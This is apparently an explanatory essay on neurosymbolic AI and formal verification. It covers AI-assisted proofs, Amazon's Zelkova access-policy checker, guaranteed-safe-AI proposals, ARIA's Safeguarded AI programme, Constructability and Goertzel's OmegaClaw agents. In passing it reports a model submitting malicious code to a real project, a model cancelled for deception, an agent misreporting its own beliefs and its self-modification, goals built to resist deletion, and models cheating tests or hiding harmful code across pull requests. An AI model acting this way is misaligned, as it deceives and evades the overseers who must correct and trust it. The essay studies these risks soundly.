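People also have to choose the problem and decide who deserves credit. Lean checks only a proof's logic, so it would have accepted the Yang–Mills proof whether or not OpenAI had cited anyone. A valid proof also doesn't show that an agent behaved well while producing it. Buzzard ran Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

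### Who gets the credit

Supporters of hybrid AI count these systems as successes for their approach. Marcus has long described AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as neurosymbolic. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, agree and propose four scales for comparing systems:

- **Reasoning** runs from implicit, inside a network's weights, to explicit steps in a formal language.
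- **Assurances** run from none to guarantees that the design enforces.
- **Interfacing** covers how well people can give the system knowledge and how well it can explain itself.
- **Learning** runs from fixed, hand-written knowledge to systems that also revise their symbolic knowledge.

AlphaProof does well on most of these. It writes explicit proofs, which Lean guarantees are correct, and it can propose new lemmas (intermediate theorems) and reuse them. A user can give it a lemma to work with, but it cannot explain why it proposed one of its own. Chiatti and colleagues wrongly describe AlphaGeometry as using Lean too, but most of their analysis does not depend on that.

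The RAIL framework is useful for comparing designs, but it can't settle which approach deserves credit. Chiatti and colleagues apply it to language models that run code or call other software, and to networks with some knowledge of physics built in. If nearly all strong systems count as neurosymbolic, their success is weak evidence that neurosymbolic AI is the better approach.

Others credit learning and see the checker as only a tool. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the Riemann proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", using a dismissive name for language models. The best evidence for this view comes from the 2025 olympiad, where language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

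We can divide the credit more fairly by asking what each system could do without one of its parts. AlphaGeometry's success clearly depended on both parts, because its symbolic program solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the network. By 2025, networks could solve olympiad problems without a checker, although one may have helped to train them.

The neural network, Claude, and the mathematician, Alpöge, deserve most of the credit for finding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the work for months and suggested combining two ideas he had seen in a simpler setting, and Claude supplied much of what followed. It is unclear whether they could have found the proof without Lean to catch errors. But without Lean, hardly anyone would have had good reason to believe the result, since Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

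### Beyond mathematics

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop at the French research organisation CNRS, identifies matching meanings and the amount of computation that symbolic reasoning requires as two difficulties in combining it with neural networks. Mathematics largely avoids both, so the combination is harder in other fields.

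The first arises when a network has to connect symbols to the world. Suppose a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network might learn to label pedestrians as red lights because the car stops either way, and checking the car's decisions would not reveal the error. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could hit someone.

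A simpler example uses pictures of three handwritten digits, with the rule that the first two must add up to the third. A network that reads every picture as 0 never breaks the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. In both examples, the system satisfies the formal rule without doing what people meant. The Yang–Mills committee faced a similar problem, but it could read the definitions and write stronger tests. Nobody can check as directly what a network has learned to label "pedestrian".

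The second difficulty is that symbolic reasoning may require a huge search. A checker follows a finished proof step by step, but a system reasoning about uncertain facts may have to consider every combination of them. Thirty facts that could each be true or false have about a billion combinations, and each extra fact doubles the number. Marra and colleagues reject the conclusion that symbolic methods can't scale. Some programs, for example, calculate upper and lower limits on an answer, narrow the gap between them, and can stop once it is small enough. But such shortcuts give only approximate answers, and how well they work depends on the problem.

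Few fields have a checker as good as Lean. Board games come close, because their rules determine who has won. Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone thought to try, though engineers can also prove some properties of software and physical systems. In protein design, a program can confirm that a design has the right electric charge and the right number of each building block, but confirming that the protein works takes a laboratory experiment. Medicine often lacks even an agreed answer to check against, and the specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions disagreed with one another.

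The housing association could use a program to check parts of its letters, and the program could easily confirm that a reply about a gas leak includes the emergency number. But something first has to recognise that a tenant who writes "the baby's room smells funny" may be reporting a gas leak, which is again the problem of matching meanings.

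## Proving that software and AI systems stay within limits

People can prove things about software, just as they can in mathematics. A test covers only the cases someone tried, but a proof can cover every case. Amazon uses such proofs millions of times a day to answer narrow questions about who can open which files. Some researchers want to extend the method to AI systems that run power grids or give medical advice. That is much harder, because the proof then depends on how the outside world behaves.

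### Checking access rules at Amazon

Amazon Web Services rents out storage and computing. Its customers write access policies to control who can use their files. Each policy is a list of rules that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, Amazon's tool for checking these policies. One of their examples is a policy for a university course, with two rules:

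1. Allow anyone to read any file in the folder cs240.
2. Deny students permission to read Answer.pdf in that folder.

Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula. Let p be the person making a request, a the action and r the file. The course policy grants a request if

(a = read ∧ r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(a = read ∧ p is a student ∧ r = Answer.pdf),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Suppose the lecturer wants to know whether anyone besides students and teaching assistants can read the files. We add the condition that p is neither a student nor a teaching assistant, and give the whole formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

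The solver can easily find some. For example, if p is a stranger on the internet and r is ClassRoster.pdf, rule 1 allows the request and rule 2 doesn't apply, because the stranger isn't a student. The stranger can read the exam answers too. Whoever wrote the policy forgot about people who aren't students.

If the lecturer changes rule 1 to allow only students and teaching assistants, the formula requires p to be one of the two and also neither, so no values can make it true. The solver can prove this without trying any file names, and the result covers every possible request, including requests for files that don't exist yet.

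A customer writes the limit as a second policy, and Zelkova checks whether the first policy allows anything the second doesn't. This can catch mistakes that are hard to spot by reading. In another of Backes and colleagues' examples, the owner of a message queue wants to accept messages from only one source. One version of the policy checks the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can send messages by leaving it out. Zelkova correctly marks that version as open to the world.

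In 2018, Amazon's systems used Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It answered 99% of a random sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. Some questions could take impractically long to answer, so Zelkova runs three solvers at once and uses the first answer. If none of them finishes in time, it returns "unknown".

XCON's engineers could read every rule in their program but struggled to predict how thousands of rules would interact. Zelkova works out the combined effect of a policy's rules automatically. It can do this partly because the policy language is simple. The language has no loops, and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

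People still have to decide what to forbid. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a policy can count as "public", which is to allow access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. People have to choose that number because no solver can work out what it should be.

Amazon now also offers a similar check on language models' answers. Software translates an organisation's written policy into logical rules, which its staff can review. It then translates each answer into the same logic, and a solver checks it against the rules. Suppose a housing association allows dogs only in ground-floor flats and only with written consent. If its chatbot tells a ground-floor tenant who hasn't mentioned consent that a dog is fine, the solver can show that the answer breaks the policy if the tenant has no written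 consent. But if the tenant wrote "the manager said it was OK", the software has to classify that as written consent or not. If the translation is wrong, the solver will reason correctly about the wrong statements, as Cyc would have done with GPT-3's translations.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Zelkova checks rules for software that Amazon runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems that act on the world. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

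Some researchers argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

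A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things besides the AI:

- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
- A verifier, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. The verifier can check either the network as a whole or each action it proposes, and the system lets the AI act only if the check succeeds.

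### A power-grid controller

Electricity grids are one use researchers have in mind. The following example is far simpler than any real grid, but it shows how the parts fit together.

Britain's grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Suppose an engineer wants a neural network to steady it by charging and discharging batteries. Let x be the gap between the actual frequency and 50 hertz. The world model is that, every second,

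next x = x + u + w,

where u is the change the batteries make and w is the change from everything else, such as people switching on kettles. The engineer assumes that w is never more than 0.1 in either direction. The specification is that x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier has to show that the network can't break this limit. A trained network is a fixed calculation, so software can divide the range of x into small intervals and work out the highest and lowest output the network could give on each. Suppose this shows that whenever the gap is 0.5 or less, the batteries reduce it to at most 0.3. Other changes add at most 0.1, so a second later the gap is at most 0.4. That is within the limit, so the same argument applies to every later second. The grid therefore stays within its limits as long as the world model stays accurate, even though nobody knows why the network chose any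 particular correction.

A real grid has far too many interacting quantities for anyone to find such an argument by hand. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) suggests training a second neural network to provide one. This network calculates a single number that measures how close the grid is to trouble, as the size of x does in the example. If the verifier can show that the controller always keeps this number below a certain level, the grid is safe according to the world model. As with proofs in Lean, such a "certificate" is hard to find but much easier to check.

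Engineers can also add a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if it is. The proof then has to cover all three working together.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a large power station fails, and w is −0.3 for one second. If the batteries have just brought the gap to −0.3, the gap becomes −0.6, which is outside the grid's limit. The proof was valid, but it applied only to a grid where w always stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

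The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough, and a proof based on a bad model could give people false confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies.

One is that the guarantee can take account of doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

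(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The grid controller takes about 31.5 million one-second steps a year. If ε is one in a billion, the formula guarantees a 97% chance of a year without a violation. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance is close to zero. The proof would then give little reason to expect the grid to be fine, though it might well be, since an error in the model doesn't always cause harm.

An error rate of one in a billion per second means roughly one error every 32 years. Power stations fail more often than that, so the engineer would have to include their failures in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people and other complex systems similarly. The model can allow a wide range of behaviour instead of predicting what people will do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of it. Allowing more behaviour makes the model more likely to be right but the proof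 harder to find. In the example, allowing w to be as large as 0.25 would let the gap reach 0.55, so the engineer would need more batteries or a better controller.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI powerful enough to be a serious danger must be able to make complicated plans that work reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This reply is weaker, because the AI's knowledge of the world might be spread across its weights in a form that nobody can audit. Proving safety also means ruling out every way the system could fail, which is harder than finding one dangerous plan that works.

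The best defense of safety proofs that depend on a world model is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. A company that tests a chatbot assumes that its users will behave somewhat like its testers, and may never write this down. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them. That is an advantage over testing, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

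### Harms that are hard to define

The grid example also has an unusually clear specification, because instruments can measure frequency. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Lying is about as hard to define, and deception was one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

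Designers can replace harm with something easier to measure, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure and still cause harm. For example, a medical chatbot that must never recommend more than the maximum dose of any drug could obey this rule and still recommend two drugs that are dangerous together.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. For example, engineers might build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. It may also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can write a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. AI could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two versions conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also require formalising what the AI should aim for.

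These replies work well for machines with a definite job and measurable ways to fail, but much less well for a general assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, where level 7 covers everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3, and nobody knows how to reach level 7.

Even a precise specification involves choices that can't be derived mathematically, such as how many blackouts a year are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the public should ideally settle such questions by deliberating together.

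### Britain's £59 million programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. The original plan, described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that makes sure another AI acts only within agreed limits.

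Dalrymple wanted AI to help draft the world models and human experts to audit them, rather than have people write them all by hand, as Lenat's team had tried to do for common sense. Each part of the programme responded to an argument that guaranteed safety is impossible or impractical.

| Part | Doubt it addressed | Planned demonstration | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software that lets experts without mathematical training build models and specifications, plus a proof checker | ARIA expanded it |
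| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification wouldn't pay | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled it |
| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation that relies on one in its daily operations | ARIA moved the main effort to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries and companies develop AI. If people believed that guaranteed safe systems could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, and earn at least 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime, they might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. These thresholds are rough because they came from a simplified game-theory model.

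By April 2025, the programme had nine research teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had reserved £18 million for one organisation to develop the specialised AI that the gatekeeper needed.

ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon do much of what the specialised team would have worked on. Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would more likely than not fund none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked about stopping it immediately.

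The decision looks right in hindsight. A year later, general-purpose Claude models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had written a verified proof checker. A specialised £18 million system would have had difficulty matching them.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as energy grids, but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a much safer channel than a general chatbot. This assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available in the meantime, an assumption ARIA considers disproved.

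Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director and published a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI by helping people prove that important software is secure.

### Proofs for production software

AI has made it easier to find security flaws. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how Anthropic's models found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had survived 27 years of careful auditing. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but fixes take time to install, and each one removes a single flaw, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

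Specialists have known for years that this works. From 2012 to 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers couldn't break, including software for a manned helicopter. The problem was the amount of work required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900.

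AI may sharply reduce the work these proofs take. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, Lean's developers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

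The zlib theorem is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean's developers were rewriting an existing library, so they had other reasons to think their version compresses files. With new software, people would need to notice what a specification leaves out. Ammann accepts that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and says getting these right for real systems is still hard. As AI takes over the proofs, people will need to spend more of their time checking specifications, and part of ARIA's tooling budget goes towards helping them do this.

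ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help create proofs for production software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test what they build in each sprint. The call for these projects closed in July 2026, and ARIA's page describes their aims but has no results yet.

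The earlier work has mostly produced foundations. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. The theory projects are meant to provide the languages in which people and AI will write world models and specifications. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of them as closed and others as still active. So far, the programme has not shown an AI system running a grid or a supply chain with a safety guarantee.

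### What the change of plan gained and gave up

The new plan suits the method better. Software runs on machines that people designed, so the world model can be much simpler than a model of a hospital or an energy market. It still needs assumptions about the hardware and what an attacker can do, but engineers can often state these clearly. Many security requirements are also easy to define, for example that nobody can log in without the right password. Results should come sooner too, because a team can release software and have experts attack it within weeks.

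Other people can also benefit from the tools, which ARIA plans to release as open source. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models with them. Models can learn to cheat on ordinary software tests, but cheating a proof checker is much harder because the proof has to cover every case.

However, the programme gave up much of its original aim of controlling powerful AI. Secure software puts outside limits on the damage an AI system can do, whatever the system is trying to do. In the UK institute's test, for example, a provably secure limit on which websites Claude Mythos 5 could reach might have kept its malicious code away from a real software project. But such a limit can't make a model honest, or stop it from misusing the access it needs for its work. The original plan was to judge an AI's actions by their effects on the world, which is closer to what people want from a system they can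 control.

ARIA also gave up its best chance to test the world-model objection. If a company had run part of a grid or a supply chain under a gatekeeper for a few years, it could have counted how often the model was wrong and checked whether the backup controller handled those cases. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices as they improve, but the programme ends in 2027.

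## Proposals for general AI written in readable code

Proving that an AI system is safe requires an accurate model of the world around it, which nobody has for most uses. A less demanding aim is to build a general system whose workings people can read, check and edit. The AI safety researchers Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon propose having language models write such a system as ordinary code. Ben Goertzel, who has pursued general AI for decades, is building one from logic, neural networks and other methods. Both proposals assume that symbolic systems are easier to understand than neural networks, which is true of small systems but much less certain for large ones.

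### Building an AI by pull request

Programmers who share a project usually submit each change as a "pull request", which shows exactly which lines they want to add or remove. Other people review the request, then merge it into the program or send it back. Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability* (2024), propose building AI systems this way:

1. Start with a simple program, which a language model may have written.
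2. Run it and find something it gets wrong.
3. Have a language model write a correction as a pull request.
4. Review the new code with other language models, test the changed part on its own, and try the system in a simulation.
5. Merge the correction if it passes, and repeat. People audit the program before anyone uses it.

Training a neural network also works by trial and error, but each correction shifts many weights at once. In these proposals, each correction is a piece of text with a date and a stated reason. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants starts marking down anyone who mentions a women's chess club. A reviewer could find the lines responsible, look up when they were added and delete them without retraining.

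Segerie and Gédéon imagine many specialised programs working together rather than one program that does everything. A robot housekeeper, for example, might have one program for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Early versions would be hybrids, with small neural networks for narrow jobs.

Their best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no neural network before 2020. It had an automatic system for testing pull requests, and its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By the standard formula, a player 780 points ahead can expect to take

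1 / (1 + 10^(−780/400)),

or about 99%, of the points. A program can therefore improve enormously without getting longer. Two other precedents are closer to the proposal because a language model writes the code, but people can read only part of each system.

| System | What people can read | What they can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish before 2020 | The whole program | Nothing, though its moves are hard to predict from the code |
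| Eureka, which writes scoring rules for training robots | The scoring rules, which beat experts' own | The network that learns from them |
| Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft | The skills it writes as short programs | The language model that writes them |

Of the three, only Stockfish was readable throughout. Although chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020.

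Voyager keeps writing new skills while it plays. Segerie and Gédéon would instead finish and check the whole program before release, remove any dangerous skills, and allow no learning afterwards. This makes the system easier to control but harder to customise, since a user who wants a new skill has to wait for the next reviewed version.

### A flower recogniser in small pieces

Before neural networks, programmers never wrote rules that could recognise photographs well or play Go at the top level. Language models might write better rules, or these skills might only work as a large set of neural network weights. Segerie and Gédéon call this question "non-connectionism scalability" and treat it as the crux of their plan.

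The first test used a class of photographs that consists mostly of daisies. The researchers divided a flower into a stem, a leaf and a flower head, and the flower head into petals and a central disk. Software cut each photograph into segments. Small networks, each with 960 weights, learned to recognise petals, disks, leaves and stems, all with about 90% accuracy. A network with only 25 weights then combined the results for petals and disks to recognise flower heads with 85% accuracy.

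Half the test pictures showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. The complete system scored 76%, and a single ordinary network with about 1,000 weights scored 92%. Dividing the job into parts that people could name therefore tripled the error rate, from 8% to 24%.

In return, Segerie and Gédéon could replace the petal network with another, trained separately on slightly different data, with no noticeable drop in accuracy. This is a small example of the customisation people want, in which one part can be changed without affecting the rest.

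Most of the proposal is still untested. The parts in the test were themselves neural networks, and Segerie and Gédéon had to sort the segments by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable. They published results on how the parts fit together but not on repeated rounds of pull requests. Language models have become far better programmers since 2024, which makes step 3 much more realistic, but that doesn't show that a readable program for general tasks is possible.

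### Goertzel's neural-symbolic programme

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) traces Goertzel's current system, Hyperon, to a time when researchers lacked the data and hardware for rapid experiments, so progress depended largely on ideas about what intelligence is. Hyperon's methods share a store of linked facts and procedures called the AtomSpace. A logic engine draws uncertain conclusions from it, an evolutionary method produces small programs, and another part directs attention. Neural networks do some of the learning. Much of Hyperon runs in MeTTa, a programming language whose programs can rewrite themselves.

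In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel argues that the safest route to general AI is an open system of this kind, running on a network that nobody owns. He was responding to Anthropic, which wants the option of a pause in AI development, and to OpenAI, which wants the United States to lead while defences stay ahead of attacks. He thinks the safety of either course depends on seven further questions. He raises the doubts in the last four rows himself.

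| Question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Will advanced AI need giant computers that governments can monitor? | No, it can run on scattered, ordinary machines | Governments would then have no practical way to enforce a pause |
| Can people see what it is doing? | They can read its inferences and search its memory | The language models in its current agents remain opaque |
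| How fast will it improve itself? | Nobody knows, but people can follow the steps | The steps may come too fast to follow |
| Can someone copy and misuse it? | A copy loses the network's shared knowledge | A state might rebuild enough of that knowledge |
| Will the network stay ahead of copies? | Yes, because more participants improve it faster | A copy may need a lead in only one dangerous field |
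| Does it favour attack or defence? | Many independent observers can find and fix flaws | Nobody can recall a released pathogen |
| Who governs it? | Its participants, within constitutional limits | The richest participants may take over |

Only the second answer is directly about readability. Most of the others describe a large, thriving network that doesn't exist yet. Goertzel treats the first answer as a fact that policy has to accept, although his own project would help make it true. If Hyperon never reaches general intelligence, or needs giant computers to do so, a monitored pause remains more practical than he suggests.

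Goertzel also wants AI that never destroys or gravely harms humanity, but he doubts that people can or should expect to command it. In his *Goals That Grow Back*, an agent "possesses" a goal if its reasoning and memory rebuild the goal after someone deletes the written version. He thinks his group's current agents can do this. That could protect a good goal from tampering, but it would also make a bad one hard to remove, even though people could read it.

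### What an OmegaClaw agent did

Those agents, called OmegaClaw, are the first Hyperon product that the public can easily talk to. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core* describes a central program of about 200 lines. According to Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, anyone can inspect and modify this program, which can use two logic engines for formal reasoning. But a language model, by default one of Anthropic's Claude models, decides when to use them. Reading the 200 lines can show how messages and memories move around, but not why Claude produced a particular reply.

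ASI Alliance also warns that an agent may take actions its user did not request or anticipate, and may change its own skills, memory and logic while running. Malicious text that the agent reads could influence its behaviour. Other agents built on language models have the same problems.

Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* gives the most detailed account of an agent at work. A colleague had asked an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick to audit its beliefs about itself. Max recorded seven, and five turned out to be inflated, which it had not detected. Later, Goertzel used language models to write a paper arguing that honesty is usually the best policy for a sufficiently intelligent agent. Max replied by pointing out that the argument assumed an agent could notice its own contradictions, though the audit suggested that it might not.

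Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about compulsory audits, which compare an agent's beliefs across different contexts whether or not it has noticed a problem. The theorem limits the agent's total dishonesty H:

H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B).

Here θ is the rate at which audits expose hidden contradictions, λ is the penalty for dishonesty and B reflects the cost of correction. The top line covers audit costs, noise and other error. The limit is useful only if λθ is greater than B. For example, if B is 1 and λ is 10, θ must exceed 0.1. If θ is 0, no penalty is large enough, because the agent can't avoid faults it can't detect.

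This is good evidence that the agent could criticise an argument and connect it with records of its own past, but weak evidence for Hyperon, because language models can find gaps in arguments without it. Goertzel calls the symbolic layer "thin" and reports no comparison with the same language model without that layer. He says only that these agents feel noticeably different from ordinary chatbots.

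The evidence that Max changed itself is weaker still. According to the essay's subtitle, the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly". When Goertzel asked about this a few days later, Max listed several audit programs it had written but said they weren't yet running in its main loop. Max's account of its history also varies. In one message, it said a colleague's challenge had exposed all five inflated beliefs, and in another, it said the challenge had caught two of seven. A readable memory should make such a discrepancy easy to settle, but Goertzel doesn't comment on it.

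Goertzel's next plan, described in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, resembles Constructability. Groups of OmegaClaw agents would take one idea at a time from research papers, build it, compare the new version with the old one, and keep the change only if it helps. His team is trying out early versions, but the full set of tests doesn't exist yet. He hypothesizes that each improvement will speed up the next, but says this "remains to be demonstrated".

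Goertzel also considers the possibility that general intelligence appears only when perhaps 20 mechanisms work together. Testing every combination of three mechanisms takes 8 versions of the system, but testing every combination of 20 would take over a million. He expects each useful mechanism to improve at least some scores on its own, which would make step-by-step testing practical. If he is wrong, his method could reject a mechanism that the finished system needs.

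### Rain, sprinklers and random strings

John Wentworth challenges the premise behind both proposals in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He starts with a small causal model in which the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

For example, suppose that in such a model the chance of rain on a spring day is 0.4 and the chance that the sprinkler is on is 0.1, independent of the rain. Either one wets the pavement, so a reader can work out that the chance of wet pavement is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.46.

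If the labels "rain", "sprinkler" and "wet pavement" are changed to "k7f", "qz2" and "m4t", the model still calculates a probability of 0.46 for m4t, but a reader no longer knows what that means. The same structure could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Wentworth concludes that the labels made the model look clear, although they play no part in the calculation.

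A label can also be wrong. Wentworth argues that understanding a system means knowing what its parts correspond to in the world, and that a part named "tree" may correspond to trees no better than an unnamed neuron does. He suggests that we may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled weight. In the discussion that followed, he extended the argument to large programs written by people, where he said many bugs occur because a variable no longer represents what its name describes.

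This matters for Constructability, because a language model can give every part of a program a sensible name. Suppose it writes this function for the housing association:

```
def reports_gas_leak(letter):
    return "gas" in letter
```

The function raises the alarm over a complaint about a gas bill and misses the tenant whose baby's room "smells funny". Its name is misleading, as Wentworth warned. But anyone who can read the second line can predict both mistakes before a tenant writes in, which is rarely possible with a trained network. This advantage of readable code comes from the short, clear calculation, not the name.

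The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Wentworth's point was important but his title was too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. If one model needs 5 of them and a neural network needs 5,000 for the same job, the first is easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't understand either one. Byrnes later compared an image recogniser with 100 million weights to one with 5 million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names. He thought the code would be easier to understand, but not by much.

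Another commenter objected that people already build large symbolic models and understand them well enough. Examples included Unity, which simulates physical worlds for games; Pixar's software for calculating how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No single person might understand all of such a program, but a team can, because its designers chose a purpose for each part.

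Byrnes accepted that such models can be useful and understandable, but doubted that anything so understandable could be enough for general intelligence. This seems right about the examples. A game engine can apply the same few laws of motion to every falling object, so a modest amount of code covers many cases. Everyday knowledge has more exceptions. For example, tyres are usually black, but not when they are covered in mud. Cyc had about 30 million rules and still fell far short of general intelligence.

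### Reading a hundred million lines

Segerie and Gédéon roughly estimate how large a general program might be. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts. At 10 lines of code per concept, the program would have about 100 million lines, which they compare to the operating system on a Mac.

A large team could read 100 million lines of code. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 300 working years, so 3,000 reviewers could finish in about five weeks. If half the code changed every year, as half of XCON's rules did, about 150 full-time reviewers could read the changes.

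The harder problem is working out what the parts do together. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs. If only one pair in a million interacted significantly, reviewers would have 50 million interactions to consider, before looking at groups of three or more. Good design can reduce this number by keeping parts separate, as in game engines, but common sense connects many subjects. Tidying a child's room, for example, may involve knowledge of allergies, sentimental value and what the child did last time.

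Automatic tests would help. Segerie and Gédéon point to the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that rate, a program of 100 million lines would need 59 billion lines of tests. Only machines could write that many, and people would have to trust that the tests covered the right things.

People would also rely on language models to review most of the changes, because the models can write code much faster than people can read it. Segerie and Gédéon cite a forecast that a leading developer in 2030 could run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of human work. They estimate that Google's engineers have put in about 0.6 million years. People would therefore have to place some of their trust in the neural networks that write and check the program, rather than in the finished program itself.

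Segerie and Gédéon accept that nobody can guarantee the coding model is safe, so they would keep it inside a laboratory and release only audited programs. This precaution looks necessary, because Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July 2026. They also assume they can neglect "deep deception", a concern they think is probably overestimated. But the only way they know to prevent it in a general superhuman system is formal proof inside giant simulations. Neglecting deep deception is the weakest part of the plan, since a capable model might hide a harmful function across several pull requests that each look innocent.

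Even so, readable code would let reviewers run one part alone, compare two versions line by line and undo a change completely. For narrow properties, they could require a machine-checked proof. Learning to read a neural network's neurons may eventually give people some of these abilities with networks, but they already have them with ordinary software.

### Could such a system compete?

Neural networks have done better in tests so far. The flower recogniser made three times as many errors as a plain network, and the purely symbolic AlexNot trails far behind the leading systems on grid puzzles. The writer 1a3orn (2023) argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that a more readable replacement for deep learning probably isn't possible. Goertzel is increasingly optimistic that his team will soon beat the leading language models in important practical ways, but his essays don't include a test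 in which it has done so.

Segerie and Gédéon reply that people program slowly, so their failure to write something by hand is weak evidence about what thousands of coding agents working nonstop could write. They also hope that plain code would run faster and learn from less data. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has tested them at close to the necessary scale.

A readable system might also struggle to compete commercially with the AI that built it. Constructability requires a very capable coding model, and a company that owns one could sell it directly instead of paying for it to write a weaker system. Segerie and Gédéon therefore want an international agreement to keep powerful AI inside laboratories. They admit that the world doesn't seem to be heading that way, and companies now sell coding agents to anyone.

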